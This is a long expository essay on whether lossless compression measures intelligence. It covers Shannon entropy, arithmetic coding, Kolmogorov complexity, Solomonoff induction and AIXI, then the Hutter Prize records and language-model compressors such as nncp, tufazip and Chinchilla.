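# Compression and intelligence: from the Hutter Prize to language models

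## What compression is and how it depends on prediction

Some researchers hold that the better a system compresses data without loss, the more intelligent it is. In the strongest version of this view, perfect compression would be enough for a system to count as intelligent.

The wording varies a good deal. Matt Mahoney (2006), in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, put one argument under the heading "Compression is Equivalent to General Intelligence". The web page of the Hutter Prize, a contest in compressing Wikipedia text, has the milder phrase "closely related to intelligence", which the podcast CoRecursive read out to its listeners. Both wordings run together three claims that need different kinds of support:

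- Prediction and compression are the same task. This is a theorem.
- Better compression indicates greater intelligence. This is an empirical claim, and someone has to measure both and see whether they move together.
- Compressing well enough is all that intelligence requires. This is a philosophical claim, since it turns on what the word "intelligence" ought to cover.

### Why a compressor has to predict

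Lossless compression encodes data in fewer bits so that a decoder can restore the original exactly. JPEG and MP3, by contrast, are lossy and discard detail that people barely notice. No program can losslessly shorten every file. There are 2^n strings of n bits and only 2^n − 1 shorter ones, so a program that shortened every n-bit string would have to give two of them the same code, and the decoder could not tell them apart. Mahoney (2010) uses the same counting argument in *Data Compression Explained* to show that fewer than 0.4% of strings can shrink by even one byte. A useful compressor therefore gives short codes to likely data and longer codes to the rest, as Morse code does by using one symbol for E and four for Q.

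If no codeword in a code is the beginning of another, the decoder always knows where each one ends. A codeword of k bits then uses up a share 2^−k of the space of possible codewords. For example, the codeword 0 rules out every other codeword that starts with 0, which is half of the space. Like probabilities, these shares cannot add up to more than 1. The average length is lowest when each outcome's share equals its probability p, so that 2^−k = p and k = −log₂ p. An outcome of probability 1/2 needs one bit, one of probability 1/4 needs two, and one of probability 1/1000 needs about ten. The resulting average length is the entropy of the source, and Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, proved that no code can achieve a lower average.

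A model with the wrong probabilities uses more bits on average than one with the right probabilities. If a, b and c have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the codewords 0, 10 and 11 average 1.5 bits per symbol. A model that assigned the three letters equal probabilities would use log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits for each.

For a long text the costs add up. The probability of the whole text is the product of each symbol's probability given everything before it, and the logarithm of a product is a sum:

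−log₂ P(x₁…xₙ) = Σ −log₂ P(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁)

The right-hand side, averaged per token, is the cross-entropy loss that pre-training reduces. A token is the word or piece of a word that a language model predicts at each step. Engineers usually calculate the loss with natural logarithms, which give a value in nats, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits. A model's total code length for a text is therefore its summed loss on that text. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, conclude that language model training already uses "a maximum-compression objective", even when nobody intends to compress anything.

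### Arithmetic coding by hand

The ideal length of a codeword, −log₂ p bits, is rarely a whole number, but codewords must be a whole number of bits long. Mahoney gives the example of a stream of equally likely decimal digits, for which the ideal is 3.322 bits per digit. Coding the digits one at a time takes an average of 3.4 bits per digit, coding them in pairs takes 3.36, and coding them in groups of three takes 3.325. Arithmetic coding treats the entire message as one group and encodes it as a single number between 0 and 1.

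To encode the message "ab" using an alphabet with P(a) = 1/2 and P(b) = P(c) = 1/4, the encoder first divides the interval [0, 1) in proportion to the probabilities: a gets [0, 0.5), b gets [0.5, 0.75) and c gets [0.75, 1). The first symbol is a, so the encoder keeps [0, 0.5) and divides it in the same proportions, which gives [0, 0.25) to a, [0.25, 0.375) to b and [0.375, 0.5) to c. The second symbol is b, so the encoder keeps [0.25, 0.375). The width of this interval is 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, the probability of the message. The numbers in the interval are exactly those whose binary expansion starts with 0.010, so the encoder sends 010. The code is three bits long, which equals −log₂ (1/8).

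The decoder repeats the steps. It reads 010 as 0.25, which lies in a's half and, after the second division, in b's part. Real formats also send the message's length or an end marker so that the decoder stops in the right place. Intervals rarely line up with binary fractions this neatly, but rounding adds a bit or two in total, however long the message is.

A model can recompute the probabilities after every symbol, using all the text so far, because the decoder has by then restored the same text and can compute the same probabilities. Any program that outputs next-symbol probabilities, from a table of letter counts to a language model, becomes a compressor when paired with an arithmetic coder, as long as the encoder and decoder compute identical probabilities.

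That condition bears on an old objection to the whole thesis, that people are good at language but very bad at compressing it. Mahoney replies that people lack only the easy part of compression, repeating predictions exactly, which a deterministic machine can do. No two people agree exactly on how probable a sentence is, and one person's estimates change with learning and forgetting, so a human decoder could not reproduce the probabilities a human encoder used. The reply seems right to me about coding, though it assumes that using language is fundamentally a matter of estimating probabilities.

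### From code lengths back to predictions

Conversely, a compressor can be used to make predictions. If it encodes a string x in ℓ(x) bits, we can treat 2^−ℓ(x) as the probability of x. The probability that symbol s comes after x is then 2^(ℓ(x) − ℓ(xs)). For example, if adding an a to a file lengthens its compressed version by one bit, while adding a b or a c lengthens it by two, the implied probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the same as in the worked example. Delétang and colleagues use this method to generate new data with gzip, a common file compressor. Gzip's implied probabilities are crude because it writes whole bytes, so adding a letter often leaves the compressed length unchanged.

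So prediction and compression are the same task, provided that "prediction" means assigning probabilities and the score is the logarithm of the probability given to what came next. Counting correct guesses is a different score. A model that always gives the right letter a probability of 0.9 guesses correctly every time, and so does one that always gives it 0.51, but the first uses 0.15 bits per letter and the second uses 0.97. The theorem also doesn't show how to find good probabilities, which is the hard part.

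### The shortest program

How far data can be compressed depends on the model, as the digits of pi show. They look random to a statistical compressor, which exploits uneven frequencies, because each digit turns up about a tenth of the time and the preceding digits don't help predict the next. With that model, a million digits take 415,241 bytes, and no coder can go lower. But Mahoney notes that some programs that print pi are as small as 52 bytes. Algorithmic compression looks for a program that produces the data, as these do.

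The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. It depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. Any C++ program can be turned into a Python one by putting a C++ interpreter written in Python in front of it. The interpreter has the same length whatever x is, and the same method works in reverse, so the complexities in the two languages never differ by more than some fixed number of bits. That difference hardly matters for a gigabyte of text, but it can be decisive for a short string. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, points out that someone free to choose the language after seeing the string can make the difference as large as they like. For example, they could legitimately choose a language in which a one-letter command prints a million digits of pi.

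No program can compute K. If one could, we could write a program that goes through all strings in order, computes K for each, and prints the first string whose complexity is at least n. This program would contain only fixed instructions and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits. If the instructions take 10,000 bits and n is a million, the whole program is about 10,020 bits long, but it prints a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print, which is a contradiction.

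A compressed file together with its decompressor is a program that outputs the data, so their combined size is an upper bound on K. Nobody has a general way to show that a file cannot shrink further. Mahoney gives the example of a billion zero bytes encrypted with the key "foobar". That short description specifies the string completely, but the string looks like noise to anyone without the key. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines randomness relative to an observer, as whatever that observer cannot predict within given computing limits. *The KoLMogorov Test* (2025) turned the search for short programs into a benchmark in which language models compress a sequence by writing code that prints it. The models of early 2025 did poorly on long sequences.

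### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff reached similar ideas in the early 1960s from the side of prediction. Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, explain his proposal with coin flips. Feed a universal computer a program whose bits come from a fair coin. A given program of k bits turns up with probability 2^−k, so the probability that the output begins with x is

M(x) = Σ 2^−|p|, summed over the minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

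After data x, the predicted probability that the next symbol is s is M(xs)/M(x). This is the share of weight held by programs that continue with s, among all programs that reproduce x, where each program is weighted by 2^−length. The weight is the chance of producing the program by coin flips, so each extra bit halves it, and a program ten bits longer weighs 1/1024 as much. After a hundred 1s, "print 1 forever" is a very short program. "Print a hundred 1s and then a 0" also fits the data, but it is longer because it has to contain the number 100, so another 1 is more likely than a 0.

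For any computable predictor q with a program of ℓ(q) bits, the mixture gives every sequence at least 2^−ℓ(q) times the probability that q gives it. The mixture's code for a text is therefore at most ℓ(q) bits longer than q's, however long the text is.

The method with this guarantee cannot be computed, and Sterkenburg, following an argument of Hilary Putnam's, shows that no redefinition can make it computable and keep the guarantee. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable, but the predictor incurs a loss of at least one bit on every bit of it.

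Sterkenburg also doubts that the theory justifies Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. The guarantee holds for any weighting that gives every predictor some positive weight, though the constants differ. Infinitely many programs have to share a total weight of 1, so long programs must on the whole get little, and a defender can cite this as a preference for simplicity. But the preference is weak, and which programs count as short still depends on the programming language. Solomonoff called his theory a "gold standard" for practical systems to approximate. Sterkenburg answers that every computable method approximates it under some choice of machine, so the advice to approximate it has little content. The dispute matters for AIXI, Marcus Hutter's uncomputable ideal agent, which combines Solomonoff induction with planning for reward.

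### Shannon's estimate for English

Nobody can compute K for English text, and nobody knows the true probabilities either. Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) used a human reader instead. The paper reduced English to 27 symbols, the letters and the space, and had a person guess text one symbol at a time. The person guessed 89 of the 129 symbols in one passage correctly. Replacing each correctly guessed symbol with a dash and keeping the missed ones compresses the passage, with the person serving as the predictive model. The result contains the same information as the original because an "identical twin" who guessed the same way at every point could restore it.

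Shannon had the guesser continue until correct and recorded how many guesses each symbol took. When the guesser could see the preceding 100 letters, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100. From these counts, Shannon calculated that the entropy was between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. The upper bound would be exact if every position in the text were equally hard to guess, and the lower bound would be exact if the guesser always faced a few equally likely letters and all others were impossible. The game cannot narrow this range because a correct first guess could have had a probability of 99% or 40%. For comparison, 27 equally likely symbols require about 4.75 bits each, and accounting for letter frequencies alone lowers this only to 4.03.

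These bounds rest on little data. Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019) report in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment Using Mechanical Turk* that Shannon's wife was the only subject, although Mahoney wrote that the bounds held for a wide range of subjects. They repeated the game online with 683 people and 172,954 predicted characters. Their lowest measured upper bound was about 1.41 bits, and extrapolating to unlimited context lowered it to 1.22. In *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, Mahoney had a compression program play the game, because he could calculate the program's entropy. The true value moved towards the lower bound as the program improved, and from this he estimated the entropy of English at 1.1 bits or less.

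Language models can now replace the guesser, and they report probabilities directly. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found code lengths within Shannon's bounds at 100 characters of context. On web text, the lengths kept falling as context grew to about 10,000 characters, with no plateau, so Shannon's range describes English predicted from about 100 characters and is not a lower limit for a compressor that uses more context. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports a loss of 2.56 nats (3.7 bits) per token, or roughly 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character at three to four characters per token. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026), without using a language model, estimates the entropy of human prose at 0.77 bits per character on a 27-symbol alphabet.

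Such figures are not directly comparable with a compressor's score. Shannon's text had no capitals or punctuation, which add about 0.25 bits per character by Mahoney's estimate, and a raw Wikipedia file also contains markup and user IDs.

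## The argument that a perfect compressor would be intelligent

Mahoney gives two arguments that good enough compression amounts to intelligence. One relies on a proof by Hutter about agents that seek rewards, and the other on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

### AIXI predicts, then plans

AIXI deals with its environment in numbered cycles. In cycle k it takes an action aₖ, and the environment returns an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ. The reward might be +1 for winning a chess game, −1 for losing one and 0 the rest of the time. The agent lives for m cycles. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its rule for choosing actions in one line:

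aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^−ℓ(q)

The last sum covers every program q that, given the actions a₁…aₘ, outputs exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. This is Solomonoff's mixture, except that the programs take the agent's actions as input. Each q is a guess about how the environment works, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. A program drops out of the sum as soon as its output differs from what the agent has seen.

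Everything to the left of that sum describes how the agent plans. The agent adds up the rewards along each possible future, averages over what the environment might return (the Σ's) and picks the best action (the max's). The Σ's and max's alternate because the agent sees each observation before choosing its next action.

Suppose that only two programs fit the history so far, one of 10 bits and one of 12, and that the agent has one action left. The shorter program gets four times the weight of the longer one. If the shorter program is correct, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives nothing. If the longer program is correct, the right button gives a reward of 5 and the left gives nothing. The expected reward is 0.8 for pressing left and 1.0 for pressing right, so AIXI presses right. If the right button's reward were 3 instead of 5, its expected reward would be 0.6 and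 AIXI would press left, even though the evidence and the weights would be the same.

Mahoney writes that Hutter proved an agent's optimal behaviour "equivalent to compressing its observations", and that the best policy is to guess that the shortest program consistent with those observations controls the environment. In the example, an agent that makes this guess presses left and gives up 0.2 of expected reward. AIXI instead keeps all the consistent programs, and it needs the rewards and the search as well as the programs' weights.

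*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives an example in which prediction is trivial but planning still matters. An agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward or climb for none. After climbing, it always slides down and receives sixteen times the reward it would get for resting in the same cycle. An agent that knows all this but maximises only its next reward will rest forever.

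Hutter's account is more careful than Mahoney's. In the Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest Frequently Asked Questions & Answers*, he lists compression and utility maximization as two key concepts for a formal definition of intelligence. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, likewise presents AIXI as combining Solomonoff's theory with sequential decision theory, the mathematics of choosing actions when the probabilities are known. The practical approximations of AIXI have the same two parts. One of them, MC-AIXI-CTW, combines a data compression method with a tree search of the kind that had worked well in computer Go. Hutter reports that it learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and Pacman without being given the rules.

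Hutter's computable version of AIXI, called AIXItl, outperforms any other agent whose program is at most l bits long and runs for at most t steps per cycle, but it needs time on the order of t·2^l. For a program of only 100 bits, 2^l is about 10^30.

### A measure of intelligence, and its dependence on the reference machine

Legg and Hutter define intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal measure of an agent π is

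Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, so simpler environments count for more. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. AIXI has the highest possible score, but this is less impressive because the measure derives from an ordering of agents that Hutter constructed to reflect AIXI's equations.

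A high score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence usually requires good prediction, but prediction raises the score only when it helps the agent get more reward. They describe an environment with very complex observations that gives full reward whatever the agent does, so an agent can do perfectly there without predicting anything.

They use Occam's razor to justify the weights. A person asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, which is also the correct answer on intelligence tests, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the sequence too and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and decision making but rejects this use of Occam's razor.

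Like Kolmogorov complexity, the weights depend on the choice of programming language, or reference machine. The choice matters little for prediction in the long run, because a different machine changes the number of errors on a computable sequence by at most a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI has no such guarantee.

Their main construction starts from any computable policy, however poor. They imagine an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight. As long as the policy's expected reward stays above some tiny threshold, AIXI follows it, and so never discovers that deviating would not have ended its rewards. In a task that gives a reward of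 1 for each correctly predicted bit, AIXI could follow a policy that gets every third bit right, and do worse than an agent that flips a coin.

This agent still compresses extremely well. While it obeys the policy, the threatening environment and the ordinary mixture give the same probabilities to everything it sees. The formulas in the proof imply that its code for its own history is at most one bit longer than the ordinary mixture's. So an agent can compress its experience almost perfectly and yet score arbitrarily close to the minimum on the Legg–Hutter measure, if we calculate the score with an ordinary machine.

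One could object that nobody would choose such a machine. In 2007 Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference for highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring a short translation to some standard machine doesn't solve this, because someone must still choose the standard machine. Making the agent explore more would help with the underlying problem, but could lead it into traps it cannot leave. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes another case, in which a "Gödel prior" stops AIXItl from taking any action.

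### Mahoney's argument from the Turing test

Mahoney's other argument does not need AIXI. What people write follows some probability distribution P. Average code length is lowest when the compressor's probabilities equal P, so an ideal compressor of dialogue must be able to compute P. For a conversation ending in a question q, and any answer a, it can then calculate

P(a|q) = P(qa)/P(q)

A machine that picks its answers at random according to these probabilities will answer as people do, so the judge will be unable to tell it from a person.

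The formula and the step from ideal compression to P are sound, but it is less clear which distribution P should be, since no two people talk alike. Mahoney first assumes that the judge and the human contestant share one distribution, then drops the assumption. He argues that variation among people helps the machine, because the judge will attribute the machine's oddities to individual differences. The kind of text is a bigger difficulty, because a perfect model of encyclopedia articles is not a model of conversation. Legg and Hutter base their version of the argument on a very large corpus of dialogue. They add that a young child knows a lot about getting around in the world that would be of little use in compressing an encyclopedia.

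Mahoney restricts his claim to AI that works through text. He accepts that nobody learns to swim or recognise a face by reading, but he thinks people can learn through words anything that a judge can test in words. For example, a blind person can say what colour the sky is.

Another difficulty is that people's answers can be wrong. If most people get a question wrong, P gives the wrong answer a higher probability. Legg and Hutter similarly complain that a machine has to fake typing errors and pretend to be slow at arithmetic to pass the Turing test. They cite a judge who took a real person for a machine because "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare". A defender of the argument can answer that P also covers what experts write. If a conversation has read like one between specialists, a specialist's answer is likely to come next, and a machine that could match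 every specialist would know more than any one person. This seems a good answer as far as human knowledge goes, but it gives no reason to expect correct answers to questions that every writer would get wrong.

The argument also concerns a perfect compressor and does not carry over smoothly to a very good one. Suppose that a text contains one hard question in every 100,000 characters, and that a model gives the right answer a probability of 1/1000 when the ideal is close to 1. Each failure adds about 10 bits to the compressed text, or 0.0001 bits per character. A model could therefore come that close to perfect compression and still fail nearly every hard question. Testing is needed to show whether real models fail in this way, and Mahoney himself wrote that it was not known whether his benchmark would lead to AI.

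He also makes a more modest argument that does apply to imperfect models. A speech recogniser has to find the text s that maximises P(x|s) × P(s), where x is the sound. "Recognize speech" and "reckon eyes peach" sound about the same, so the recogniser needs a language model's estimate of P(s) to choose the first, which is far more probable. Better estimates of P(s) help with scanned text and translation in the same way.

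Language models have since passed a version of the Turing test. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that judges chose GPT-4.5 over a real person 73% of the time when it was prompted to adopt a human persona, and 36% of the time without that prompt. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* describes the study, now published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, as the first to find that judges identified models as human as often as they did real people. The conversations lasted 5 or 15 minutes, according to Neuroscience News' *Advanced AI Passes the Turing Test for the First Time*.

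The result supports Mahoney's expectation that good language models would pass, but it does not test his argument. The models were far from ideal compressors, and their developers had trained them to follow instructions and give answers people prefer, which moves their probabilities away from those of ordinary text. Not every model can pass, either. In the group conversations of *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people's accuracy ranged from 64% to 74% depending on which small open model they faced. The models' messages were on average more than three times as long as people's. A machine that drew its messages from P would not show this difference.

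Philosophers have long objected that a machine could in theory pass the Turing test by looking up its replies in an enormous table. Legg and Hutter report that David Dowe proposed ruling this out by adding a requirement to the test that the machine have a compressed representation of its subject.

### People compress badly and discard detail

Mahoney thinks people compress text badly only because they cannot repeat their predictions exactly. He says they can do the hard part, because they can tell at once that "roses are red" is likely and "roses are rod" is not. But good compression requires accurate probabilities as well as a correct ranking. Thomas Cover and Roger King had people bet on the next letter of a text, and from the results they estimated that the entropy of English is at most 1.3 bits per character. Mahoney thinks this figure is too high because people overestimate the chances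 of rare events. If he is right, people's probabilities are inaccurate as well as hard to repeat.

Another objection is that minds are lossy. People remember the point of a paragraph but forget its wording, which a lossless compressor must preserve exactly. Mahoney replies that the wording adds few bits. If there are 1,000 ways to write a sentence, specifying one of them takes log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits. A sentence of 100 characters takes about 100 bits at one bit per character, so discarding the wording would save about a tenth. The 1,000 is only an illustration, but even a million paraphrases would take only about 20 bits.

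The reply works for text but not for sound. By Mahoney's own figures, good-quality compressed speech took about 8,000 bits per second when he wrote, while the words alone would take about 20. Nearly all of a lossless audio compressor's output therefore encodes something other than the words.

Hutter argues that noisy data would be no problem for a contest, because any lossy compressor becomes lossless if we add a table of corrections, and every contestant has to encode the same noise. He also points out that apparent noise can carry information, since typing errors may reveal the writer's keyboard layout and hence their country. He is right, but a bit saved by modelling typing errors counts for as much as a bit saved by understanding the article. A lossless score also doesn't measure skill at deciding what to discard, which Mahoney observes is an AI problem because it requires knowing what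 people can and cannot perceive.

### The information bottleneck

Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed a general rule for what to discard, the information bottleneck: keep only what helps to predict some chosen target. Let X be the input, Y the target and Z the compressed representation of X. The mutual information I(X;Z) is the number of bits that knowing Z saves, on average, in encoding X. The best representation minimises

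I(X;Z) − β × I(Y;Z)

where β sets how much a bit about the target is worth. Suppose X is a number from 1 to 8, all equally likely, and Y is whether it is odd or even. Copying X keeps 3 bits, of which 1 is about the target. Keeping only "odd" or "even" takes 1 bit, and that bit is about the target. With β = 2, copying scores 3 − 2 = 1, keeping "odd" or "even" scores 1 − 2 = −1 and keeping nothing scores 0, so "odd" or "even" is best. With β = 0.5 it scores 0.5, and it is better to keep nothing.

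In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby claimed that neural networks learn to do this by themselves. In their experiments, training began with a fitting phase in which the network's internal representations gained information about the target. A longer compression phase followed, in which the representations lost information about the input. They argued that the compression phase helps explain why deep networks generalise to data they have not seen. If they are right, this would be direct evidence that learning is a kind of compression.

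The evidence soon became mixed. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that in 2018 Saxe and colleagues found no compression phase in networks that used ReLU, a common activation function that turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) notes that these networks still generalised well. The original networks used tanh, which flattens out at −1 and 1. As the weights grow during training, more of its outputs move close to those two values. Researchers who estimate information by sorting outputs into bins will then measure a loss of information, whether or not the network has discarded anything useful. However, Gabrié and colleagues found in 2019 that ReLU networks can compress when the input contains information irrelevant to the task.

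Much of the remaining dispute is about measurement. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) describes the common estimators as highly sensitive to their settings. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) avoids much of this problem by studying networks whose internal values are all binary, in cases where reliable estimates are possible. It concludes that compression does not necessarily indicate better generalisation.

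Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, revive the idea for language models, with the preceding text as X and the following text as Y. They tracked three OLMo2 models through pre-training. The 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models showed both phases, but the 1-billion-parameter model did not, and it drifted away from the theoretical optimum late in training. Across 47 open-weight models, the ratio of information about the following text to information about the preceding text correlated with average scores on six benchmarks (r = 0.52). Information about the following text alone did not (r = 0.08). Scores correlated more strongly with how much a model's representations distinguished answers that people preferred from answers that they rejected (r = 0.76).

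These are correlations across models that differ in many other ways, and the estimates use at most four tokens of context. The results make it plausible that large language models compress in the bottleneck sense, but they don't show that this is why the models work.

The findings do weaken the objection that minds are lossy. A language model's internal representations can leave out most of what it has read, yet it can still compress text losslessly because the arithmetic coder encodes the information that the model's predictions don't provide. Forgetting a detail worsens compression only if that detail would have helped predict what comes next.

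### Schmidhuber on curiosity

An AIXI with a badly chosen machine fails because it does not explore, and Hutter leaves open whether AIXI in general would need an extra reward for curiosity. Jürgen Schmidhuber had already proposed such a reward. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), an agent's reward is the number of bits by which learning shortens its code for the data it has already seen.

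Random noise is boring and earns the agent no reward, because no amount of learning will shorten its code. A pattern that the agent has fully learned is also boring, even though it compresses very well, because its code is already as short as it will get. A million digits of pi are interesting at the moment when the agent discovers the rule behind them and their code shrinks to the length of a small program. According to Schmidhuber, the thing an observer finds most beautiful among comparable things is the one they can describe most briefly using what they already know. He defines interest as the rate at which that description gets shorter.

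On this account, how well a system compresses is separate from how fast it is improving. A language model with fixed weights may compress text far better than a child can, but only the child is still learning. A perfect compressor could not improve, so it would never receive a curiosity reward.

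## The Hutter Prize, language-model compressors and the size of the model

A language model with fixed weights compresses text well because it has already learned from other text. Anyone comparing it with a compressor that starts from nothing must decide whether to count the weights, which store that learning, as part of the compressed size. On one billion bytes of Wikipedia, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla beats the record-holder of the Hutter Prize if its weights are not counted, but makes the file 140 times larger if they are.

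### Why the prize counts the program

Marcus Hutter started the Hutter Prize in 2006 with a fund of 50,000 euros and the file enwik8, the first 100 million bytes of an English Wikipedia dump. In 2020 he switched to enwik9, the first billion bytes of the same dump, and raised the fund to 500,000 euros. An entry that is x% smaller than the previous record earns x% of the fund, if x is at least 1.

An entry consists of a compressor and the archive it produces. The archive is itself a program, which has to print enwik9 exactly without any other input, and the score is the combined size of the two. In the Hutter Prize's *Frequently Asked Questions & Answers*, Hutter justifies counting the program's size with an extreme case, a 1 GB decompressor that contains enwik9 and prints it. Its archive could be empty, so the entry would score zero bytes if only the archive counted. Less blatantly, an entrant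 could put a dictionary or a trained neural network in the decompressor. Counting the decompressor's size removes the advantage of moving information into it from the archive.

Hutter also counts the compressor's size, because an entrant could otherwise do all the work in advance on any hardware and submit a "compressor" that only writes out the finished archive.

He also has a reason that applies when nobody cheats. If a model M takes L(M) bits to describe, the total code length for data X is

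L(M) + log₂ 1/P(X|M)

If a model stores the whole file, the second term is zero but the first is as large as the file. A model that treats all files as equally likely has a tiny first term, but its second term is as large as the file, so it achieves no compression. Hutter says one can prove that the model with the smallest total gives the best predictions of future data. On this view, the score should include the model's size because counting it guards against overfitting, or fitting the accidents of one data set.

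The programs may use at most 10 GB of memory and 100 GB of disk, and no graphics processor (GPU). The time limit depends on the machine and is about 49 hours on the contest's test laptop. Hutter wanted people with ordinary computers to be able to compete. One of the most successful contestants had written to him that the best machine available had 512 MB of memory and was a 20-minute bicycle ride away. Hutter considered penalizing running time instead of capping it, but the theoretical penalty is one bit for each doubling of the time, so a program that took 30 days would be penalized only 21 bits more than one that took a second.

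### Context mixing and the record

Alexander Rhatushnyak's phda9 set the baseline for enwik9 at 116,673,681 bytes in 2019. Over the next five years, four winning entries cut this by 5% to 110,793,128 bytes, or about 0.89 bits per character. The current record holder is fx2-cmix, from September 2024, which Orav and Knoll (2024) describe in *fx2-cmix*. Awards since 2006, as listed in the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, total less than 38,000 euros.

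In April 2026, fx2-cmix was still the last entry on that list. Developers have since built on fx2-cmix. Ibrahim Marcouch wrote cmix-lex, and *cmix-obias* is a modified version of cmix-lex prepared as a prize submission. The published description of cmix-obias mentions no award.

The winners all use context mixing, a method that Matt Mahoney's PAQ programs made the standard for this kind of contest. The compressor predicts the file one bit at a time. Many small models each estimate the probability that the next bit is a 1, and each looks at a different context, such as the last three letters, the previous word or the position in a table. A mixer then combines their estimates pᵢ into a single probability p, using a weight wᵢ for each model:

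ln(p/(1−p)) = Σ wᵢ × ln(pᵢ/(1−pᵢ))

Suppose one model assigns a probability of 0.9 to a 1 (odds of 9 to 1) and another assigns 0.6 (1.5 to 1). If both weights are 1, the odds multiply to 13.5 to 1, a probability of 0.93. This is higher than either model's prediction, which makes sense if the predictions rest on independent evidence. If they rest on the same evidence, the mixer should use smaller weights, and weights of one half give a probability of 0.79.

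The mixer learns the weights by adjusting them after each bit. If the bit is a 1, it raises the weights of the models that favoured a 1 and lowers those of the models that favoured a 0. A weight changes more when its model's probability was further from 1/2 or the mixed prediction was further off. An arithmetic coder encodes each bit using p, and the decoder makes the same adjustments after restoring each bit.

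Orav and Knoll's program runs 461 models. Some of their improvements involve simple grammar. The program strips endings from words, recognises articles and conjunctions, and leaves some of them out of the context so that it contains more of the informative words. Other improvements involve layout, such as tracking whether the text is inside a link, a list or a template.

### Learning while compressing

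Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs on the same file, without prize money. It ranks them by the total size of the compressed file and the decompressor, excluding the compressor, and accepts programs that are too slow or need too much memory for the prize. In March 2026 Fabrice Bellard's nncp was first with 107,261,318 bytes, including 628,955 for the decompressor. It took 2.8 days to compress the file, whereas gzip takes 101 seconds but produces output three times as large.

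Nncp uses a Transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. Trained weights would normally make such a decompressor enormous, but nncp avoids this through online learning. The encoder starts with a network whose weights come from a fixed recipe. It predicts the first piece of text, encodes it, trains the network on that piece and moves on to the next. The decoder builds the same starting network, decodes the first piece and trains on it in the same way, which gives it the network it needs to decode the second. Only the recipe and the code have to be sent. As always, the two sides must compute identical probabilities, so even their rounding errors have to match.

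The compressed size is then the sum of the network's losses over all of its training, including the early part, when it predicts badly. A network that learns fast can therefore compress the data better than one that learns slowly but predicts slightly better by the end. The usual test of a language model measures only how well it predicts after training.

In October 2026 the company Tufa Labs published a compressor that combines online learning with some training in advance. *tufazip* (He, 2026) reports a total of 105,388,353 bytes. The compressor's Transformer has 163 million parameters, which would take 326 MB at two bytes each, about three times the reported total. He instead trained a model with 34 million parameters in advance and compressed it to 4.33 MB, or about one bit per parameter. The program copies that model's two trained layers to make twelve, which then diverge as they learn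 from the file. The decoder repeats this learning. Including the pretrained model reduces the total only if it saves more than the 4.33 MB it takes up. Cmix-obias uses the same idea on a much smaller scale, with 23,002 bytes of pretrained weights.

Tufazip ranked second on Mahoney's benchmark when He submitted it on 7 September. *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* (Downing, 2026) reports that by late November a dozen hybrid compressors had better scores, and that none relied on a neural network alone. So mixing different kinds of predictor still helps even when entrants are allowed to use powerful GPUs.

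### Language models as compressors

In a paper at the 2024 ICLR conference, Delétang and colleagues took the opposite approach to nncp. They kept the weights of already trained models fixed and measured how well the models compressed text, images and sound. The paper did more than any other to make machine-learning researchers think of language models as compressors.

Their three data sets, each 1 GB, were enwik9, greyscale patches of photographs from ImageNet, and recorded speech from LibriSpeech. They cut the data into chunks of 2,048 bytes, roughly a page of text, and compressed each chunk separately, because their language models could take in only a short stretch at once. Chunking handicaps ordinary compressors. Gzip shrinks enwik9 to 32.3% of its size when it processes the whole file, but only to 48.1% in chunks. Chinchilla 70B shrank it to 8.3% in chunks.

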